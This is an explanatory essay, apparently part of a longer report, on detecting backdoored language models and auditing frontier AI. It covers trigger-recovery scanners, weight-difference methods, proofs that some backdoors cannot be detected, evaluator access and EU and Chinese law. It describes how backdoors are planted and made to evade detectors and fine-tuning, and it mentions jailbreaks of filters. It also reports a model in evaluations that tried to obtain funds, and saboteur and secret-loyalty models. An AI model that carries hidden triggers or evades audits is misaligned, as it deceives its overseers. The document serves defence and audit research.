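If the auditor could recover the trigger itself, confirming the backdoor would be easy. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for open-weight models that tries to do this. It relies on three common properties of backdoored models:

- They tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. Given only the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation, they may write out parts of those examples, including the trigger.
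- When the trigger is present, the model's attention (the mechanism that weighs different parts of the input) concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. The reply also becomes unusually predictable.
- Part of the trigger often works as well as the whole, so the scanner doesn't need to recover it exactly.

The scanner collects memorised text, picks out suspicious fragments, and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. It needs no training and no prior knowledge of what the backdoor does.

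On backdoors that produce a fixed reply, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen is a small number for this purpose. By the same formula that applies to any test with no sightings, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as

$$1-0.05^{1/13}\approx 21\%.$$

A public library that scanned thousands of uploads would need a much tighter bound. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger models.

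Microsoft also warns that the scanner works less well when the backdoor can produce many different outputs, such as insecure code. The scanner relies on memorisation, but Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of it in their own backdoored model.

Running a suspect model to look for its trigger carries some risk, and Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, avoids it by reading only the weights. If fine-tuning taught a model to watch for a certain word, the early layers should respond to that word more differently than to others. Let $x_k$ be the internal representation of token $k$ as it enters a layer, measured on the trusted original model. The size of the change for that token is

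$$s(k)=\lVert \Delta W\,x_k\rVert.$$

Ranking tokens by $s(k)$ alone doesn't work, because all fine-tuned versions of a model tend to change in similar ways. The rankings from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how many standard deviations $s(k)$ is above its average across several clean versions. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", this score ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

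Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and tested it on 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, and it ranked part of the trigger first every time. But it recovered nothing against the strongest attackers, who designed their backdoors with the method in mind, and some of these backdoors worked as well as before. The method may also work less well on larger models. Both models have fewer than 400 million parameters, and Khilar cites a different weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

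The backdoor works without the trace that identifies its trigger. When Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that the method reads, the trigger still worked 97% of the time.

### What cryptography rules out

All of these detectors can fail, and for some kinds of model, every efficient detector provably fails. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on all the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly.

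Write $h$ for an honestly trained model and $\tilde h$ for one with a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test $A$ that runs in a reasonable time, the difference

$$\bigl|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\bigr|$$

is negligible. In other words, no practical test does noticeably better than guessing.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two levels of access. The black-box result covers any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. If digital signatures are as hard to forge as cryptographers believe, nobody without the key can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers. This result does not rule out finding the backdoor by reading the weights.

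Even a tester with white-box access, who sees all the weights and the training data, can't tell whether the model has a backdoor. This stronger result covers only two simple types of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems, such as finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, are too hard for any efficient algorithm.

Khilar lists later proofs for some image models and for a class of deeper networks, where the result holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. None covers a large language model trained in the usual way. The proofs give reason to doubt any claim that a scanner catches every possible backdoor, but they aren't evidence that language models in use contain undetectable ones.

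The proofs also assume an adversary who controls the weights or the random numbers used in training. Many real attackers might have less control and, for instance, only be able to add bad examples to data that somebody else will train on. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that backdoors planted only through the labels of training examples can't have this kind of protection.

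Suppose an attacker has a secret rule $V$ that decides which inputs count as triggers, and plants it by training a model on $m$ labelled examples. If the model then responds correctly to new triggers, training has learned $V$ from those examples. A defender with $m$ labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and learn $V$ too. If $V$ is too complicated to learn from examples, training can't plant it.

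Adding a secret key doesn't change this. If the key arrives with the prompt, a defender who sees the model's full input can read it. If the key is in the weights, the model can only have learned it from the labelled examples, so the same argument applies. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who can edit the weights directly.

Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was simple, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together as the number of examples increased. When the rule was designed to be hard to learn, both stayed at chance.

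The defender in this proof already has many examples of triggers, which someone auditing an unfamiliar model lacks. The result is more useful after an attack has been discovered, when the operator may have logged enough triggered prompts to work out the rule and block new ones. It does not show whether an auditor can discover the backdoor beforehand.

How much the cryptographic results matter therefore depends on who trained the model. A company that trains its own model on text from the web mainly has to worry about poisoned data, and Kaneko's result is reassuring there. Someone who downloads finished weights from a developer they don't trust can't rule out a well-made backdoor with any scan, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that some backdoors would survive further fine-tuning. They suggest checking the training instead, by having the developer prove that it ran an agreed procedure on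 agreed data, using random numbers it didn't choose. Such proofs currently take far more computation than the training, and they don't help a customer who also relies on the developer to decide how to train the model.

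## Who can test a model without its filters, and what do the rules require?

Anyone can run an open-weight model without its developer's filters. With a closed model, an outsider needs the developer's permission or a law that compels the developer to give access. A few organisations now have that permission, and they publish their results alongside tests of the finished products. Readers need to know whether a score describes the model with or without its filters, because filters can make an otherwise dangerous model harmless.

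### One name for several test subjects

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports on at least three systems under the model's name. Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in production. In those tests, Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, and refused malicious requests least often. Customers may see more refusals with the production safeguards on.

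Another test measured how well the model could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant, which has had less safety training. Its weights differ from those of the released model, so no customer can use it. The test gives a rough idea of what someone could get from the released weights by training away the refusals.

The system card's claims about jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) apply to a third system, the model with its filters on. Anthropic found no critical-severity jailbreak, and it made its cyber filters broad for now, which causes more false alarms.

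| What the tester runs | What the result describes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The finished service | What users get while this set-up lasts | What the weights can do if someone gets past the filters |
| The released weights without filters | What a thief, or a user with a perfect jailbreak, would have | How much of this ordinary users can obtain |
| A helpful-only variant | Roughly what the weights could do after someone removed the refusals | How the released model behaves |

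The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the second kind of test on two OpenAI models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

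The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, which puts its failure rate on this network below 22%, by the same formula used for any test in which the event never occurs. The conditions favoured the attacker, since nobody was defending the network and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. OpenAI had also switched off the cyber safeguards, and AISI warns that the results therefore don't show what the public can do with these models.

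A long attack gives filters many chances to intervene. If an attack takes $N$ steps and a filter blocks each one with probability $b$, independently of the others, the chance of finishing is

$$(1-b)^N.$$

If an attack takes 200 steps and each has a 5% chance of being blocked, the chance of completing it is about 1 in 29,000, even for a model that never fails without filters. Real attackers would do better, because they can reword a blocked request, split the work between accounts or find a jailbreak that works every time. AISI's result is still the right one for judging how much depends on the filters and what would happen if someone stole the weights. To learn how well the filters work, a tester would have to run the same attack with them on. Outsiders can't reliably make that comparison by themselves, because they may not know that a safeguard is active, as with Fable 5's invisible safeguards.

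### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss too much. Nobody can try every input, so such an audit can prove that failures exist but not that there are none. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. The auditor also can't study an input or output filter separately from the model behind it.

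White-box access also makes the search for failures faster. Suppose an auditor wants to know how each of $d$ numbers in an input affects the score $f(x)$ of some harmful output. With the weights, one calculation gives all $d$ slopes. Without them, the auditor has to change the numbers one at a time and estimate each slope from

$$\frac{f(x+\epsilon e_i)-f(x)}{\epsilon},$$

where $e_i$ changes only the $i$-th number and $\epsilon$ is a small step. For a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that takes about 150,000 queries for a single step of the search. The advantage is smaller for language models, because an attacker can't change a word by a small amount, but methods that use the slopes find strings of apparent nonsense that a person would never think to try.

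Later experiments give this argument mixed support. On AuditBench's hardest models, tools that read the activations did no better than ordinary chat, so white-box access doesn't help an auditor whose tools are poor. Petrowitsch and colleagues got much better results by comparing a model's weights with its predecessor's, which requires access to both sets of weights. The point about filters has held up best, since Qiu and colleagues encountered that problem with DeepSeek's hosted service.

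Developers' main objection is that deeper access could leak the model or their trade secrets. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* agrees that black-box access carries fewer such risks, and adds that it works on models of any internal design. Google went further in 2021 while lobbying the European Union over a draft of the AI Act, saying there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

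They answer that auditors can work with the weights without taking a copy. One option is a research API that runs the auditor's analysis on the developer's servers. The developer could also give auditors a mock model to write their tests on, then run those tests on the real model.

Such an interface can leak more than it appears to. Suppose it reveals the activations $h$ that enter a layer and the result $Wh$ that comes out. After $d$ suitable queries, where $d$ is the length of $h$, the auditor can put the inputs side by side in a matrix $H$ and the results in a matrix $Y$, and recover the layer's weights from

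$$W = YH^{-1}.$$

If $d$ is 4,096, 4,096 queries are enough. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure in which developers can object to particular requests and someone rules on the objections.

Auditors could also work in the developer's own secure rooms. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Financial auditors see confidential accounts under non-disclosure agreements and legal rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rival companies keep trying to hire them.

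These measures take money and staff time, and developers have good reasons to offer no more access than the law requires. But the argument about leaks looks weaker than it did in 2024, because the leading American developers have begun to give outsiders access.

### What evaluators can see and what they can publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, was getting employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. This arrangement is close to the secure rooms that Casper and colleagues proposed.

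It differs greatly from METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5 only a month earlier, when METR (2026) had API access for ten business days and used five tasks to judge whether the model would greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. METR did not try to assess the model's alignment, so its test is not evidence about whether Opus 5.5 has hidden behaviours.

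Under the new arrangement, METR publishes its own reports. Anthropic can't veto them but can require redactions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers can't check whether the missing evidence supports the conclusions.

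An earlier exercise left fewer gaps in the evidence. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Apart from those noted in the report, no redactions mattered to METR's conclusions. That report covered the risk of misaligned agents inside the companies. Evidence of how fast a company's research is progressing is more valuable to competitors, which may explain why Anthropic removed more of it.

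OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations that will work inside the company. Each has an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

| Evaluator | What it could use | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
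| AISI, on OpenAI's Astra models | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with cyber safeguards off | AISI published its results and a technical report |
| METR, on Claude Opus 5.5 | API access for ten business days | Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR approved it |
| METR, inside Anthropic | Employee-like access | Anthropic can redact but not veto |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Access within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact and request delays |

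SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that METR has too few people for the job and no authority that Anthropic can't take back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

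The criticism about authority is the hardest to answer, because better staff or stricter conflict-of-interest rules wouldn't change it. It is a reason to give evaluators legal powers, but their findings still have some value in the meantime. METR's disclosure about the redactions was unwelcome, but Anthropic had agreed in advance to let METR publish it.

EconoTimes also reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as much as access. Every arrangement in the table is weak on repeatability, because another group needs the developer's consent to run the same test on the same system.

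Politicians face similar limits when they ask questions after something goes wrong. In 2026 Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic about three security incidents during its own evaluations, including one in which a model tried to obtain funds. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs, so three incidents would be about one in 47,000. But Casar's office complained in a follow-up letter that the company hadn't fully explained which models, tests and dates the runs covered. Without that information, outsiders can't tell what the rate applies to or whether there were other incidents.

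### Can a developer vouch for its own weights?

Outsiders can't rule out a planted behaviour by scanning a model, so they depend largely on the developer to show that nobody had a realistic chance to plant one. Anthropic makes part of this case in its risk reports, which it began publishing in February 2026. In the February report, it argues that subtly misaligned models are hard to produce and describes controls that an insider would have to get past, including automated monitoring of how staff use Claude Code, checks on proposed changes to the company's code, and security around the weights.

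The first argument fits some of the evidence. Anthropic had deliberately trained Treutlein and colleagues' saboteur models, and their behaviour in an audit exposed them. But Lamerton and Roger gave small models a secret loyalty to a politician, which no audit found unless the auditors knew the politician's name. Lamerton and Roger had full control of the training, which a lone insider at a large company would not have. The argument therefore relies heavily on the company's controls over training.

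The August report showed gaps in the controls. The February report had overlooked the feedback platforms where contractors used models without the biological-weapons filters. The Next Web reports that outside vendors vetted these contractors, often poorly, and that a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the model, and staff who read the other 62 found no clearly concerning misuse.

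That search was for dangerous biology, so it wouldn't find harmless-looking examples written to plant a behaviour in a model. Poorly vetted contractors could plant one this way, because human feedback normally goes into training. There is no evidence that anyone tried this. Anthropic concluded that other, similar problems were now more likely to exist without its knowledge.

In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it raised the estimate because of uncertainty after recent incidents in cyber tests. It also published Claude Mythos 5's review of the draft, for which Claude had access to internal documents. Claude objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the incidents most informative about alignment.

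Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was moderately reassured, on the assumption that Anthropic wasn't silently leaving out the worst. An outside audit could test that assumption. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has the power to demand one but had not done so when the report came out.

### European law separates the model from the system

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems, which is nearly the same as the distinction between weights and deployment. Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, whether its developer sells access or publishes the weights. According to the Act's recitals, such models "do not constitute AI systems on their own". They become systems when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface.

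The developer of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model, inform the companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must run adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

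These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act also gives the Commission a right that METR lacks, to test a model without relying on the developer's goodwill. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply, is more specific about filters. For models with systemic risk, signatories agree to give independent evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only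 variant if one exists. This commitment doesn't cover models that are similar to others already shown to be safe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

Responsibility for a modified model depends on what changed. For changes to the weights, the main test in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines is the amount of computation used. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

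Perplexity's retraining of R1 shows how high that threshold is. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token. DeepSeek pretrained the base model for R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (3.7\times 10^{10}) \times (1.48\times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3\times 10^{24}.$$

If Perplexity's 40,000 examples averaged 2,000 tokens and it trained on them once, the training used 80 million tokens, or about one part in 185,000 of the original computation. That would be far less than a third, so the guidelines would not treat Perplexity as the provider of a new model, even though the training changed how the model answered questions on about 300 political subjects. The measure is easy to apply, but it is a poor guide to how far behaviour has changed, since a few dozen examples can add or remove a behaviour. R1's original pretraining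 also falls below the $10^{25}$ threshold, so the presumption of systemic risk wouldn't apply to it on that basis.

By contrast, a company can take on heavy duties without changing the weights. If it turns a general chatbot into a tool for screening job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it changed only the system prompt and the stated purpose. The chatbot's original provider must then give the company information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out such uses. The Act originally scheduled most duties for high-risk systems to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

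### Chinese law regulates the service

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which have applied since 15 August 2023, regulate services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that offers such a service, including through an API, bears the legal responsibility of a producer of online content for its model's output, whether the weights are its own or another developer's. The measures don't apply to organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China.

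When a provider discovers illegal content, it has to stop generating and transmitting it, correct the problem by measures such as further training of the model, and report to the authorities. The law therefore requires action at both the deployment level and the weight level. An earlier draft gave providers three months to prevent the same content from recurring, by retraining or similar means, but the final version dropped the deadline.

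Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment. Under TC260-003 (2024), a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, a service being assessed should refuse at least 95% of sampled questions that it ought to refuse and at most 5% of those that it ought to answer. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

A service can reach these figures with filters, training or both, which fits what Ablove et al. and Naseh et al. found in DeepSeek's products. The limit on unnecessary refusals may also help explain why some Chinese models give the government's position instead of declining to answer, but nobody has shown this. Any censorship that comes from training also affects people who download the weights in countries where the measures don't apply.

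### Chinese weights in American companies

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on US companies' use of Chinese open-weight AI models. According to The Record's account of the report, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), companies such as Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor have adopted these models because they are cheap, capable and easy to adapt. The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open models as an alternative.

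The time needed to remove the model would depend on how a company uses it. A company that only sends prompts can switch models fairly quickly, though it will need to rewrite some prompts and repeat its tests. One that has fine-tuned the weights on its own data would have to repeat that work on a different model. Models trained on a Chinese model's answers are harder to trace because they may reproduce some of its behaviour without containing any of its weights. Whoever writes a ban would also have to specify whether it covers R1 1776 and Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1, which American companies made by retraining DeepSeek's weights.

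The case for open weights is that outsiders can check them, as Rager and colleagues did with R1 1776 and Cohere did with Qwen. A customer that runs the weights on its own machines can also block the model's network traffic and keep its data from the developer, which it cannot do with a service hosted in China. A federal agency that buys a closed American model cannot inspect it this way and has to rely on the developer and the evaluators the developer has invited.

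Being able to inspect a model's weights helps only if somebody does it, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was already in wide use before Cohere reported the upload attempt. No scan can rule out a well-made backdoor, so the chairs' concern about critical infrastructure is reasonable even for weights that have passed every available test. But the same concern applies to weights from any developer the customer doesn't trust, and a closed model gives that customer fewer ways to inspect it.
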